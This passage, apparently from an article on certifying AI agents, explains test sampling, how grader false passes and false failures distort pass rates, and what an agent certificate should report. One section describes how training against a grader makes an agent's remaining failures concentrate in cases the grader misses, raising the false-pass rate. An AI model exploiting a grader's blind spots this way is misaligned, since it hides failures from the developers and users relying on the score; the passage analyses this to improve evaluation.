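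The best test plan depends on what the developer wants to show. A developer who wants to show that an agent reliably handles one kind of refund should repeat that task many times. To show that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of the requests an office receives, the developer could instead draw 299 requests at random from the office's real work and run each once. If the agent passes them all, the limit in the earlier table applies directly.

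Repeating a test cannot make up for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Li and colleagues based their tasks on confidential business cases but do not claim these are a random sample of office work. Their standard errors describe uncertainty about similar tasks, not about the requests a particular company will receive.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Grading errors change the pass rate even with unlimited attempts. Let p be the true success rate, g the share of real successes that the grader fails, and f the share of real failures that it passes. Then

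observed pass rate = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

If both error rates are known, the true rate is

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (1 − g − f)

Datacurve estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's grader rejects 24% of correct solutions (g) and accepts 8.5% of incorrect ones (f). At those rates, a perfect agent would score 76% and an agent that never succeeded would score 8.5%. An observed pass rate of 50% would correspond to a true success rate of about 61%.

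False failures can make a strict standard almost impossible to meet. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good attempts at random, even a perfect agent has only a 5% chance of passing 299 attempts in a row. A developer can have people review each failure, as long as they also confirm the real ones. This review won't catch false passes, because it covers only failures.

False passes are more dangerous because they hide the failures the certificate is supposed to rule out. If the grader misses half of all failures, 299 passes in a row show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%. If it always misses one kind of failure, the agent could fail that way on every attempt and still have a perfect record.

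Training on the grader can also increase f. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 attempts, and the grader catches 36 of the failures and passes the other 4. Training removes 30 of the failures that the grader catches but none of those it misses, because the agent already gets full reward for them. The agent now fails 10 of 100 attempts, and the grader still passes 4 of them, so f has risen from 10% to 40% even though the grader hasn't changed. An error rate measured on another agent, or on the same agent before training, would therefore be misleading. The developer should measure it by having people review a random sample of the trained agent's passes. If they find no false passes in a sample of 59, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passes are false.

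A faulty simulated user can cause errors too. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated users' follow-up messages for invented or contradictory facts that could affect the task. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample. The flag rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 23.9% with another, so these mistakes could affect some agents' scores much more than others'.

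Certification needs a separate rule for software faults. Li and colleagues count a crashed test or a failed connection as a failure by the agent, but the version of ThinkingBox in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports such faults separately. A certificate based on that version should state how many attempts were excluded, because the agent may have caused some of the crashes.

Grading errors also cluster by task. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) describes a Microsoft audit that flagged 22 flawed tasks in two current benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. A wrong answer key will usually fail a good agent on every attempt, while a random fault affects only some attempts. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of attempts at random, a perfect agent's pass^20 falls to 82%, but it falls only to 99% if the same 1% comes from a few broken tasks.

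### What a certificate should include

Some AI certificates cover organisations rather than agents. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company that meets it has shown that it follows certain procedures, but not that a particular agent completes refunds correctly 99% of the time.

A certificate for an agent needs enough detail for a reader to judge what the test could have missed. For the trained Qwen model, the published information would fill one in as follows:

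| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 507 synthetic tasks in five business areas, absent from the training set but similar in kind to the training tasks |
| Attempts | 20 per task, with a cooperative simulated user |
| Result | 60.8% of attempts passed (95% interval of about 57% to 64%), and 107 tasks passed every time |
| Grader | Comparison of the final records with one expected state, plus a language model's check of the final message in 30 tasks |
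| Grader's error rate | Not reported, although people inspected every task |
| Relation to training | The same kind of check supplied the whole training reward |

The last two entries are the weakest part of this certificate. The same check was used to train the agent and then to evaluate it, and nobody has published how often that check passes a bad attempt by the trained agent. Reviewing a few hundred of the attempts it passed, including what the agent told users, would fill much of this gap at a small fraction of the cost of the training run.

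The certificate should also name the exact version of the model, its tools, the policy it followed and its limit on turns. The trained Qwen model learned to wait for a manager's approval under one hotel group's rules. If another group allowed staff to make the same change without approval, the developer would have to test whether the model follows the new rule or still waits for approval.
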